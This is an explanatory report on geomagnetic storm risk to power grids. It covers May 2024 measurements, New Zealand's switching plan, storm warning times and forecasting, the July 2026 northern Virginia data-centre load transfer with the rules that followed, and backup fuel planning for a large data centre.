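The Sun produced at least seven CMEs between 7 and 11 May. The storm began at about 17:15 universal time on 10 May, and Dst reached its minimum of −406 nT about nine hours later, compared with −589 nT in March 1989. The 2024 storm was the first G5 storm since October 2003, although G5 storms occur every 33 months on average. Elvidge and Themens (2025) estimated that a storm of its magnitude occurs once in 12.5 years and one of its duration once in 41 years.

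According to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, GICs reached about 30 A at substations in Mexico, 50 to 62 A in two Russian transformers and 113 A in New Zealand. The New Zealand figure is a neutral current, so it is about 38 A per phase, half the level at which NERC requires a heating study.

Surprisingly few of the American GIC records were usable. The researchers started with 413, discarded 357 because of faulty readings, gaps or coarse timing, and had 47 sites left after removing duplicates.

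The storm interrupted satellite operations, especially in low orbits, where drag increases as the upper atmosphere heats and expands. It also degraded satellite navigation, which many American farmers use to steer their machinery. The storm arrived during spring planting, so farms in the Midwest and Southwest lost production.

Data centres seem to have had no trouble. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and studies their outages, interviews operators after major storms and monitors press coverage. *Why didn't data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?* (Davis, 2024) reports that the institute found no evidence of disruption from the May storm or from a weaker one in October. Operators might not have counted a few seconds on battery power as a disruption.

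Davis credits the grid operators' preparations, the data centres' own power equipment and "a dose of good luck". Grid operators treat most storms as routine and can correct the voltage swings. Many data centres convert the incoming supply to direct current and back before it reaches the servers, which filters out harmonics up to a limit. The timing may also have helped, because the fastest magnetic changes over the Americas came late on a Friday evening in the eastern United States, in a mild month when power demand is usually modest.

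### Why a near miss is weak evidence

Davis estimates that the 1859 storm was two to four times as intense as anything in 2024, which roughly matches the range of disputed estimates of its size. The recent estimates of −866 and −964 nT are a little over twice the 2024 value, and the older estimate of −1,760 nT is more than four times that value.

Doubling a storm's strength can much more than double the damage, because equipment usually withstands the current until it passes some limit, as the failure curve in the 2026 loss models shows. In this example, a new transformer carried 20 A per phase in May 2024, and its current grows in proportion to the storm's strength.

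| Storm compared with May 2024 | Current (A per phase) | Chance of failure, midpoint 75 A | Chance of failure, midpoint 125 A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same size | 20 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Twice as strong | 40 | 4% | 0.06% |
| Four times as strong | 80 | 57% | 10% |

The two midpoints give very different risks in a large storm, but both imply that nearly every such transformer would survive a storm like May 2024's. Protective relays behave similarly. None of Hydro-Québec's seven compensators tripped until the harmonics passed their limits, and then all of them tripped within a minute.

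One storm without a blackout is weak evidence that a grid is robust. Suppose an engineer thinks a grid is equally likely to be fragile, with a 10% chance of a blackout in a storm of this size, or robust, with a 1% chance. If the grid survives, the probability that it is fragile falls only from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

The mild outcome in May 2024 is better evidence against models that predicted damage from that storm itself, such as the simulation in which 323,000 Virginians were at risk of losing power.

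New Zealand's measurements are a reason for concern about larger storms. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5 Storm* (Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, 2025) puts the storm at only about 10% of the extreme scenario used for planning. The paper also scales NERC's 100-year benchmark to the latitude of the country's main magnetic observatory, which gives a peak rate of change in the magnetic field of about 310 nT per minute. The observatory recorded 321 nT per minute in May 2024. This suggests that NERC's latitude factor is too low at middle latitudes, though data from one station can't confirm it.

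### New Zealand's planned switching

New Zealand was one of the few countries with a tested national plan. After a storm in November 2001 damaged a transformer in Dunedin beyond repair, the grid operator, Transpower, wrote a procedure for protecting the lower South Island. In August 2022, researchers from the University of Otago joined Transpower's operators in their simulation room to extend the procedure to the whole country. The researchers checked whether each proposed disconnection would reduce the GIC, and the operators checked whether the grid would remain stable. The final plan disconnects 24 lines and part of one transformer while keeping every customer supplied.

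Transpower used the plan for the first time in May 2024.

| Universal time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 May, 17:28 | A transformer at South Dunedin trips |
| 17:44 | NOAA issues a G4 alert |
| 21:08 to 21:17 | Transpower switches lines in the South Island |
| about 22:37 | Magnetic changes peak at the North Island stations |
| 22:54 | The storm crosses the G5 threshold |
| 23:34 | NOAA issues a G5 alert |
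| 23:43 | The alert email reaches New Zealand |
| 11 May, 00:03 to 00:13 | Transpower switches lines in the North Island |
| about 12:29 | The fastest magnetic change in the country, 478 nT per minute, occurs in the far south |

The switching took about ten minutes on each island, but the G5 email arrived 49 minutes after the storm crossed the threshold. By then the magnetic changes had peaked in the North Island. They were small there, and the worst of the storm came more than 12 hours later in the south, so the delay did no harm. A storm that peaked in its first hour would have done so before the North Island finished switching.

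The plan appears to have roughly halved the current at the most exposed substation, Halfway Bush in Dunedin. One transformer there carried a measured peak of 99 A. The researchers' model gave 102 A with the switching and 200 A without it. The reduction is a model estimate, but the close match with the measured peak makes it credible. The model greatly overestimated the currents at one other substation, Invercargill.

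Switching also moved some current to other substations. In the model, peak GIC fell at 30 of the 91 earthed substations, by 12 A on average, and rose at 14, by 3 A on average. Most of the increases were at substations that had little GIC to begin with.

The South Dunedin trip shows how losing one transformer can increase the current in others nearby. It raised the modelled current at Halfway Bush from 51 to 102 A, even with the switching in place. Engineers think that sulphur built up inside the transformer, rather than the storm, caused the trip.

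### What the switching would be worth in a larger storm

*Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton et al., 2025) estimates how much such measures would save New Zealand in an extreme storm. One author works for Transpower, which supplied data and some funding. The team assumed that a substation drops out if its GIC exceeds 500 A and that power returns within six days. They calculated the lost output with four economic methods, so the results below are given as ranges.

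| Measures | Cost (NZ$) | Lost output (NZ$) | Saving per dollar spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.74 to 1.48 billion | |
| Switching | 250,000 | 0.74 to 1.47 billion | 28 to 55 |
| Switching and islanding | 500,000 | 0.65 to 1.32 billion | 181 to 330 |
| Blocking devices at 12 substations, with switching and islanding | 24.75 million | 0.34 to 0.63 billion | 17 to 34 |
| Blocking devices at 34 sites, with switching and islanding | 68.75 million | 0.24 to 0.48 billion | 7 to 15 |

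Switching alone has an excellent benefit-cost ratio because it costs almost nothing, but it barely reduces the loss. This is consistent with the large effect at Halfway Bush, because if an extreme storm drives ten times the current of May 2024, halving it still leaves five times the 2024 level.

Choosing a measure by its ratio alone could also leave most of the avoidable loss in place. Islanding has the best ratio but saves up to NZ$165 million in total, while the smaller set of blocking devices saves up to about NZ$850 million.

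All these ratios assume that the storm happens. If such a storm occurs once in 250 years on average and the devices last 40 years, they have about a 15% chance of facing one. The expected saving per dollar then falls to between 2.4 and 5.1 for the smaller set of devices and between 1.1 and 2.2 for the larger set, before discounting future benefits. The smaller set still looks worthwhile, but the larger one is closer to breaking even.

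However, the estimates leave out damage to industrial plants. At the Tiwai Point aluminium smelter, molten metal would solidify after about four hours without power, and replacing the equipment would cost about NZ$500 million.

### What other operators did

Most operators chose cheaper and less drastic measures than New Zealand's. For *Brace for Impact*, LaNeve, Oughton and colleagues (2025) contacted 303 operators of power grids, satellites and aircraft. The 55 who responded reported 149 protective actions over the whole solar maximum, which included the storms of May and October 2024.

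Before a storm, 96% of power companies alerted their staff and 58% put teams on standby. Only 29% cancelled routine maintenance, 8% switched lines and 4% activated devices that block GIC. None reported replacing equipment afterwards. Satellite operators mostly kept their satellites running because they thought lost service would cost more than the likely damage.

The count of 149 is hard to interpret, since a staff email and a major change to the grid each count as one action. Operators who take storms seriously were probably more likely to answer the survey, so operators as a whole may have been less prepared than those who responded.

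One power operator complained that a G5 warning "does not provide sufficient detail about the storm severity" to choose the right measures. The complaint is reasonable, because G5 covers such a wide range of storms that an operator who took drastic action at every such warning would usually do so unnecessarily.

### Days of rough notice, minutes of firm notice

Warning begins with images from telescopes that block out the Sun's bright disc, which can show a CME leaving. Forecasters use its speed and direction to estimate when it will arrive, which gives hours to days of notice. The images don't show which way the magnetic field inside the CME points, so forecasters can't yet say with confidence how strong the storm will be.

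Firm notice comes when the cloud passes satellites about 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun, which measure its speed and magnetic field directly. Scientific American's *U.S. Sharpens Surveillance of Crippling Solar Storms* puts the warning time at roughly 20 minutes to an hour, and *A gray-box model for a probabilistic estimate of regional ground magnetic perturbations* (2019) gives a typical range of 15 to 60 minutes.

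The notice is simply the remaining distance divided by the speed of the solar wind:

- at 400 km/s, about 62 minutes
- at 800 km/s, about 31 minutes
- at 1,500 km/s, about 17 minutes

The storms that need the most preparation therefore tend to allow the least time for it. The 1859 cloud took 17.6 hours to reach the Earth, averaging about 2,400 km/s. At that speed, operators would have less than 11 minutes' warning, barely enough for New Zealand's switching. Fast clouds usually slow down on the way, so the actual warning would probably be a little longer.

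NOAA launched a new satellite, SOLAR-1, to this upstream position in September 2025. SatNews' *NOAA Activates First Dedicated U.S. Space Weather Satellite* (2026) reported its activation in June 2026. SOLAR-1 photographs the Sun's outer atmosphere and measures the passing solar wind, which NOAA had relied on ageing satellites to do. It makes the warning more reliable but does not lengthen it, because it sits at about the same distance as its predecessors.

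### Forecasting where the current will flow

Upstream readings show that a storm is coming, but an operator also needs to know which part of the grid it will hit. In September 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* introduced a machine-learning system that predicts where a storm is likely to cause damage, 30 to 60 minutes before it arrives. That is about how long a storm takes to travel from the upstream satellites to Earth, which suggests the system relies on their readings. A good local forecast would be far more useful to an operator than a G-scale grade for the whole planet.

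*Global geomagnetic perturbation forecasting using Deep Learning* (2022) describes a model that takes two hours of solar wind measurements and predicts magnetic disturbances around the world 30 minutes ahead. It runs in under a second. Its developers compared it with earlier models on the storms of August 2011 and March 2015. To estimate the current in a particular transformer from the forecast, an operator still needs a map of how well the rock conducts electricity and a model of the grid.

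Physics-based simulations have had mixed results. Three global simulations run on solar wind measurements from May 2024 produced magnetic disturbances whose correlation with those recorded at American stations ranged from 0.21 to 0.65. In the 2019 gray-box study, adding machine learning to the simulation NOAA uses improved every measure of accuracy considered.

The British forecasting system SAGE issues two forecasts of geomagnetically induced currents 30 minutes ahead. Sidik reports in *U.K. Space Weather Prediction System Goes Operational* that, in one storm, the system's later real-time estimate fell between the two. Such a range can be more useful than a single number if it is narrow enough to act on.

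The shortage of extreme storms is a harder problem than choosing a model. Continuous upstream measurements go back about 30 years, so they should contain only two or three storms as large as the one in May 2024, and they contain none like the 1859 storm. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) includes a fairly demanding test, in which the model forecasts the May 2024 storm using only examples from 2010 to 2015. Even a good score would be weak evidence of how well the model could forecast a storm twice as strong.

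Models trained on upstream readings may also underestimate the largest storms, because they would learn the apparent levelling off that Sivadas and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean.

Any forecaster is likely to raise many false alarms, because dangerous storms are rare. Suppose a grid meets 41 strong storms in a decade and only one would damage it. A forecaster that flags 90% of dangerous storms and 10% of harmless ones would raise about four false alarms for every correct one.

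That may be acceptable if the response costs little. Acting makes sense when the probability of damage exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If switching lines costs NZ$1 million in extra risk and expense and would prevent a NZ$50 million loss, it is worth doing when the chance of damage exceeds 2%. But the added risk can be hard to express in dollars. Hazards Forum's *Storm warning* records a concern that operators might disconnect equipment on poor information and set off cascading blackouts.

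### What to do with half an hour

Grid operators can do a lot in 30 minutes if they have already decided what to do. They can switch lines according to a tested plan, reduce the flow on heavily loaded lines, increase reserves of reactive power and stop any tests. With a prepared design, they could also separate a small part of the network and run it independently. They can't work out a safe switching plan from scratch in that time, and bringing lines back from maintenance or starting large steam-driven generators usually takes hours. Operators therefore need to begin these slower steps on the rough warning from the solar images, when the storm may still turn out to be harmless.

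Most of a data centre's useful preparation also comes earlier. Davis recommends running generators under load for several hours, since short tests can miss serious faults, and checking that fuel suppliers could still deliver in a regional blackout. Davis also suggests deciding in advance which computing work to slow down or stop so that the fuel lasts longer.

In the last half hour, staff can halt maintenance, start the generators and check that they work. An AI company can save the state of its training runs and stop them, which frees backup power for services that people are using. It can also send users' requests to data centres on another grid, if those have spare capacity.

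Switching to generators before the storm arrives would protect a single site from voltage dips and harmonics. If dozens of large sites switched at once, the grid would lose a large block of demand just as its operators were preparing for the storm. Data centres that plan to disconnect early should agree with the grid operator on when and how gradually to do it.

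## Northern Virginia, July 2026: 3,800 MW of data centres leave the grid

On the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia moved about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid to their own backup power in less than two minutes, without being asked to by PJM or the local utility, Dominion Energy. It was the largest such load transfer PJM had ever experienced. A short circuit on a single power line set it off, and there is no sign that a geomagnetic storm played any part. But a storm would also disturb the power supply, and this event is the best evidence so far of how a large cluster of data centres reacts to such a disturbance.

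### Two minutes on a Wednesday morning

PJM and Dominion gave their preliminary findings two weeks later. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line at 7:56:09 and caused a short circuit between two phases. The wire apparently came loose because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. The line's protection worked as designed and cut off the fault within two or three grid cycles, about 33 to 50 milliseconds.

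Many short circuits clear by themselves, for instance when a branch falls away from a line, so circuit breakers usually reconnect the line automatically. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage across the area. Judging by Dominion's log, the line short-circuited six times in 81 seconds before the breakers stopped reconnecting it.

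The first large block of data centres, 2,970 MW, left the grid during this sequence. Losing this load raised the voltage. Lines use reactive power in proportion to the square of their current, so they needed much less after the load dropped, but the capacitor banks that had supported the heavier load were still producing it. According to PJM, the high voltage then caused a second block of 1,099 MW to leave.

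To bring the voltage down, relays and operators disconnected capacitor banks and connected two reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Nearby generators also absorbed some reactive power. The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 Hz because power stations were producing more than customers used. Most of the surplus flowed into neighbouring grids, and PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, while NERC's rules allow 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

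Their users probably noticed nothing. Batteries and generators carried the servers, as their designers intended, and the grid had to deal with the consequences.

### Three totals for one event

The two drops total 4,069 MW, more than the grid lost on either of the measures that PJM and Dominion published.

| Measure | Before (MW) | After (MW) | Fall (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the two drops | | | 4,069 |
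| Dominion's zone | 17,448 | 13,579 | 3,869 |
| Whole PJM system | 99,984 | 96,205 | 3,779 |

PJM and Dominion did not explain the gap, but it is small enough to have ordinary causes. Some data centres in the first block may have returned before the second block disconnected. Customers who stayed connected would also have drawn slightly more power at the higher voltage, and a 1.5% increase in their demand would account for the missing 200 MW in Dominion's zone. The further 90 MW for the whole system could be rising demand elsewhere, which is usual on a summer morning.

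The times are harder to reconcile. Dominion logged the second drop at 7:57:40, but PJM's chart shows demand already down by the full 3,779 MW at 7:56:45. Dominion's log also lists three capacitor banks at 7:56:10, 23 seconds before it records any loss of load. If they tripped on high voltage, as others did later, some data centres must have disconnected at the first dips. The simplest explanation is that parts of the log lag behind events. In that case both blocks may have disconnected within about 36 seconds, and the operators had less time than the log shows.

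The loss was 3.8% of PJM's demand but 22% of the demand in Dominion's zone. Dominion puts the maximum loads of its two northern clusters at about 4,250 MW in Loudoun County and 2,190 MW in Prince William County. Around 60% of that combined maximum left the grid at once.

### Why they left together

A data centre protects its servers with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over within a fraction of a second when the incoming voltage goes outside set limits. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of a similar event in July 2024, describes how UPS systems differ in what they do next.

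- A battery-based system feeds the servers until the grid's voltage recovers, normally within milliseconds, and then switches back. The grid loses the load only briefly.
- A rotary system stores energy in a flywheel and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. Staff usually have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.
- A counting scheme, which can be added to battery systems, keeps track of voltage dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, it moves the site to backup power and leaves it there until someone reconnects it.

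Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a set of NERC slides, calls this last design "3 strikes you're out". It works badly with automatic reclosing, because a single permanent fault on a line can produce three dips in well under a minute. Every nearby data centre with the same settings then leaves the grid at the same moment.

This happened on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester failed on another 230 kV line. The breakers' attempts to reconnect produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to 25–40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid, of which about 1,260 MW left on the third dip and stayed off for hours. The voltage peaked at 107% of normal and the frequency at 60.047 Hz.

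Placing the logs of 2024 and 2026 side by side shows that the two lines tried to reconnect on almost exactly the same schedule.

| Seconds after the first short circuit | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt to reconnect | 0.5 | within about a second |
| Second attempt, one end of the line | 16 | 16 |
| Second attempt, other end | 21 | 21 |
| Third attempt, one end | 76 | 76 |
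| Third attempt, other end | 82 | 81 |
| Largest loss of load | 16 (1,260 MW) | logged at 24 (2,970 MW) |

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first in both 2024 and 2026. In 2026, Dominion logged the main loss eight seconds after the third dip, so counting schemes are again a likely cause. PJM and Dominion have said only that the cause was probably the data centres' ability to ride through voltage disturbances. The quick return in 2026 shows that the staff or the settings had changed since 2024.

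NERC published its review in January 2025 and advised utilities to consider the effect on data centres when they set their reclosing schemes. Eighteen months later the reclosing schedule had not changed. There may be good reasons for that, since changing it could leave customers without power after ordinary faults. But a longer gap before the second reclosing attempt, which caused the third dip, might have kept some sites connected. With the usual settings, a site would stay connected only if the third dip came more than a minute after the first.

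Between the two events, on 17 February 2025, Dominion's zone had another sudden transfer of about 1,500 MW. The problem also occurs outside Virginia. POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* reports that NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW of data-centre load in 2025, and many of more than 100 MW.

Shalin Savalia, who wrote that commentary and designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, thinks the industry built a protection system without coordinating it. Engineers normally set protective devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait. Data-centre companies instead copied the same designs from campus to campus, each with cautious settings, because losing a rack of servers is expensive and a needless switch to batteries costs almost nothing. Each setting makes sense for its own building, but the settings aren't coordinated with one another, which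 was also the flaw in Hydro-Québec's relay settings in 1989.

### The rules that followed, and those still missing

Regulators were already working on the problem when the line failed. In May 2026 NERC had issued its most serious kind of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). An earlier alert had found that utilities generally lacked adequate ways of handling data centres. The new one set out seven "essential actions", including the following:

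- Planners should collect each site's UPS settings, and the voltage and timing at which it would reconnect.
- They should work out which faults could make many data centres leave together.
- Transmission owners should test new sites with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal, with the computers installed and running.
- They should install fault recorders at data centres.
- Grid operators should set up direct communication with them.

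Utilities had to report their progress by 3 August, but the alert was not a binding standard and carried no penalties for inaction. It was addressed to utilities and grid operators, and data centres had no obligations under NERC's standards.

On 16 July, six days before the load transfer, FERC ordered NERC to write binding rules. FERC argued that voluntary timelines did not provide enough certainty. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the first standards and 1 March 2027 for a plan for what would follow.

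In August, NERC (2026) opened for comment draft standards on how data centres connect to the grid, what data they share with operators, and how they coordinate their protection and record disturbances. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the standards had passed their final ballot. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, whereas in May NERC had been considering a threshold of 20 MW at 60 kV. The higher threshold leaves out many medium-sized sites, and a few dozen of those with identical settings could together cause a loss like the one in 2024.

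The first standards do not say how deep or how long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate. This ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance, called ride-through, failed in July. NERC (2026) told Texas's grid operator in August that it wanted a foundation in place in 2026 and had left out technical details that were still changing or might differ between regions. NERC expects ride-through requirements to become part of a standard in 2027, and a working group published a draft of the minimum requirements eight days after the July event.

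In September, David Souder, who heads PJM's system operations, told a committee that "this type of operation is unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for data centres of 50 MW or more, starting on 16 January 2027. According to PJM (2026), these would have reduced the effect of the July event if data centres had followed them. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC also submitted its proposal to FERC in November. Texas has had ride-through requirements in force since 1 August.

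PJM would give existing data centres a year to comply, which may be too short. Some sites need only new settings, but Savalia warns that others need new firmware or design changes that take several years. Savalia also warns that some equipment cannot ride through disturbances at all. Until those sites change, more large transfers are quite likely. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

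Wind and solar plants once posed a similar problem, disconnecting during minor disturbances because of their inverters' settings. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and similar plants later came under mandatory standards.

### Would a storm make data centres leave?

All three large transfers in Virginia began with a short circuit on an otherwise healthy grid. NERC's review of 2024 and the findings on July 2026 cover only faults of that kind. The rest of this section is therefore inference, based on those events and on how storms affect grids.

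PJM issued two geomagnetic warnings in July 2026, but the dates rule out any obvious link with the load transfer. The warnings were for a K index of 7 or more from 1:00 on 4 July to 8:00 on 5 July (PJM, 2026). They expired 17 days before the line failed, and the failure was mechanical.

PJM was cutting customers' demand in a heatwave until about 21:00 on 3 July, four hours before the first warning took effect. Alerts for hot weather and low voltage still covered 4 July. A severe storm could easily arrive on a day like that, when the grid has little reactive power to spare.

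PJM reports no comparable load transfer during those warnings or during the much stronger storm of May 2024, so a storm of that size probably does not make large numbers of Virginia's data centres leave the grid. A bigger storm might, and Virginia now has more data centres than it did in 2024.

The voltage sag from a storm is unlikely to make data centres disconnect on its own. Saturated transformers pull the voltage down gradually, and not very far until the grid is close to collapse. In Walling and Taylor's simulated storm, the ordinary voltage stayed above 95% of normal, whereas the short circuits of 2024 pulled it below 40%. A scheme that counts voltage dips would probably not count a 5% sag.

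Sudden steps in voltage are more of a concern. The voltage drops each time a capacitor bank or compensator trips, and a storm can trip several in quick succession. Quebec lost its first three compensators in about 16 seconds in 1989, coincidentally the same interval that separated the first and third dips in Virginia. Nobody knows whether such steps would be deep enough to count as dips. But if a transformer fails or a line faults during a storm, the breakers can start a reclosing sequence like July's on a grid that is already weak.

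Harmonics could also make a data centre leave, and the result depends on how its UPS measures voltage. Suppose the supply has sagged by 5% and saturated transformers have added a second harmonic equal to 5% of the normal voltage. At the worst alignment, the waveform is

v = 0.95 cos θ + 0.05 cos 2θ

Its positive peak is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00, exactly normal. Its negative peak is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, or 10% too low. A UPS that checks the average size of the voltage over a cycle (its root mean square) sees

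√(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.951

and stays on the grid if its limit is 10%. A UPS that checks each peak is right at the limit, and a little more distortion would make it switch to batteries. The second harmonic in this example is about the size that Hydro-Québec's readings suggest for its worst storms, if the utility expressed the difference between the peaks as a share of the normal voltage.

UPS systems that convert the supply to direct current and back tolerate distortion fairly well. Others run in an economy mode that passes grid power straight to the servers, so they may have to switch away from the grid sooner. Operators choose the mode, and grid planners often don't know which one a site uses.

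A storm would also make the problem larger than July's because it lasts for hours, giving each data centre many chances to disconnect. With every burst of activity, more of the sites that need staff to reconnect them would tend to end up on backup power, and cautious staff might wait until the storm had passed before reconnecting. How long the sites could stay on backup power depends on their fuel.

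The storm would also reach several states at once, whereas the July fault affected two neighbouring counties. If all 10,000 MW of PJM's large computing sites disconnected together, and the grid frequency rose in the same proportion as in July, it would reach about 60.24 Hz. That is an extreme case, and the rise would not be exactly proportional. Local voltage problems would probably come first.

### Help or harm?

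If many data centres left the grid during a storm, the first effect would probably be helpful, because a grid with less load needs less reactive power and is further from voltage collapse. In July, demand in Dominion's zone fell to 78% of its previous level. If the current in every line had fallen by the same proportion, the lines' reactive losses would have dropped to 0.78², or about 61%, of their previous level.

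The relief could be large compared with the reactive power that transformers draw during a storm. Dominion reported that one generator close to the fault absorbed 266 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) in response. In Walling and Taylor's example, a saturated transformer draws reactive current equal to 13% of its rating, or about 65 Mvar for a 500 MVA transformer. The surplus at that one generator would therefore have supplied about four such transformers.

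If a storm made power stations trip as well as data centres, the lost load would help to balance the lost generation. Utilities deliberately disconnect customers for the same reason when a collapse threatens. Quebec's relays did this too slowly in 1989, but data centres can leave the grid within seconds without interrupting service to their own customers.

Location matters, though, because reactive power does not travel well over long distances. In the Virginia model, the most exposed transformers are around Richmond, well south of most of the data centres. Relief in Loudoun County would help transformers near Richmond mainly by reducing the flow on the lines between the two areas.

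The harm could come from the rise in voltage. Higher voltage makes a transformer's magnetic flux swing further in each cycle, which leaves less room before the core saturates. If a core has 15% to spare at normal voltage, a rise to 107% of normal, the peak in July 2024, would cut that to about 8%. A smaller GIC would then saturate it.

In a transformer that is already saturated, a sudden rise in voltage deepens the saturation only briefly, until the core settles back into a state in which its lopsided pulses of current average out to the GIC. After that, the reactive power the transformer draws is roughly proportional to the GIC multiplied by the voltage, so a 7% rise in voltage adds only about 7% to the demand. The output of the capacitors still connected rises with the square of the voltage, so it increases by about 14%. Deeper saturation alone is therefore unlikely to cancel the relief.

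The greater danger probably comes in the minutes after the transfer. High voltage can damage equipment, as it did in Quebec after the grid broke apart. It also forces operators to remove voltage support that the grid needs during a storm. By 8:00 on 22 July, Dominion's network had several fewer capacitor banks and two more reactors in service. If the GIC had surged at 8:05, those changes would have worsened the shortage of reactive power. Capacitor banks normally need several minutes to discharge before they can be switched back on.

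The data centres would add to the shortage if they then reconnected all at once. NERC warned in its 2024 review that uncontrolled reconnection could itself be a problem. In July the customers chose when to reconnect, and did so within 30 minutes. This was harmless on a healthy grid, but during a storm the reconnection could coincide with the next burst of GIC.

A single large transfer early in a storm would more likely prevent a collapse than cause one. Repeated, unpredictable departures and returns seem more dangerous, because each one forces operators to readjust the voltage while the storm is also changing it. A loss several times larger than July's might push the voltage so high that generators and lines began to disconnect. A simulation that combined GIC with realistic UPS settings could test these predictions.

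Ride-through rules would remove some of the accidental relief but make data centres more predictable, which is probably a good trade. Operators can obtain the relief on purpose. During the July heatwave, PJM warned large customers that it might direct them to run on backup generators, and asked for a federal emergency order permitting this. With a similar arrangement for storms, PJM could move data centres off the grid in stages, keep enough capacitors connected, and decide when each site returned.

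The rules proposed so far may still not cover harmonics, the most storm-like disturbance. PJM's requirements cover voltage and frequency, so a site could meet both and still disconnect because of harmonics. NERC's recommended test changes the size of the voltage but not the shape of its waveform. Adding a second harmonic to that test would show which data centres can stay connected in a geomagnetic storm.

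## A 100 MW data centre in a long blackout

The data centres that left Virginia's grid in July 2026 returned within half an hour, so they burned little of their stored fuel. A severe geomagnetic storm could leave a region without power for hours or days, and areas that lost transformers might wait a year or more for replacements. Suppose such a blackout reaches a site that draws 100 MW, including cooling, and has 2 MW diesel generators with enough fuel for 12 hours at full load, which Davis gives as the minimum at most data centres.

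### The first minutes

When the grid fails, the site's UPS batteries can usually carry the load for only a few minutes, according to Power Magazine. In that time the generators have to start, synchronise with one another and take over.

The site needs 50 generators running at full output. If each has a 1% chance of failing to start (an assumed figure), the chance that all 50 start is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With two spares, the chance that at least 50 of the 52 start is about 98%. These figures hold only if the generators fail independently, but bad fuel could stop many at once.

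Fuel goes bad because data centres rarely use it. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) says the company's generators run for under three hours a year, so 12 hours of fuel would last more than four years. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) recommends storing ordinary diesel for no more than two years, unless the operator regularly tests it and filters out water and microbes, which can clog a generator.

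AI sites may also wear out their backup equipment faster. Malik (2026) reported in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid swings in power demand were making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or fail far sooner than expected.

Cooling is the most urgent need. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes AI data centres in which each rack of chips gives off about 140 kW of heat. If a rack held 100 litres of water and the pumps stopped, the water would warm by 140 ÷ (4.19 × 100), or about 0.33°C per second. That is 20°C in a minute, so the pumps need battery power as much as the chips do.

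### Twelve hours of diesel

Once the generators are running, the limit is fuel. Western Global, which sells fuel tanks, cites a consumption of 141.9 US gallons (537 litres) an hour for a 2 MW generator at full load, or about 0.27 litres per kWh. For 12 hours, the site needs:

- energy: 100 MW × 12 hours = 1,200 MWh, or 1.2 million kWh
- fuel: 1.2 million × 0.27 = 324,000 litres

That is about ten road tankers of 32,000 litres each. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* uses a figure about 3% higher. The company sells gas generators that compete with diesel, but the figures are close enough that its commercial interest hardly matters here.

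Uptime Institute requires 12 hours of fuel at the sites it certifies, and many sites store enough for 48 or 72 hours. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours. The operator can make the fuel last longer by switching off computing work. The last column assumes that the load is cut to 40 MW and that surplus generators are turned off so the others run efficiently.

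| Storage at full load | Litres | Tankers | Duration at 40 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 324,000 | 10 | 30 hours |
| 48 hours | 1.3 million | 41 | 5 days |
| 72 hours | 1.9 million | 61 | 7.5 days |
| 96 hours | 2.6 million | 81 | 10 days |

Most sites would start with some of this advantage, because they run below full capacity. Davis found that plans for shedding work in a grid failure were still uncommon in 2024, though some operators had them. An operator that made its plan during the blackout would lose the early hours, when shedding work saves the most fuel.

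### What to switch off first

Model training is usually the first thing to stop, because a pause does little lasting harm. An abrupt stop wipes the chips' working memory, but developers lose only the work done since their last checkpoint, a regularly saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that the company trained its model on 6,144 chips for about three weeks and restarted 103 times. Power events made its entire fleet unusable several times. Reflection saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps, each step being one update of the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives an average step time of 20 seconds for Meta's large runs. At that speed, Reflection would have saved a checkpoint every 83 minutes, and an abrupt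 stop would have lost about 42 minutes of work on average. Reflection typically lost about another hour when restarting, mostly because the chips took time to return to full speed.

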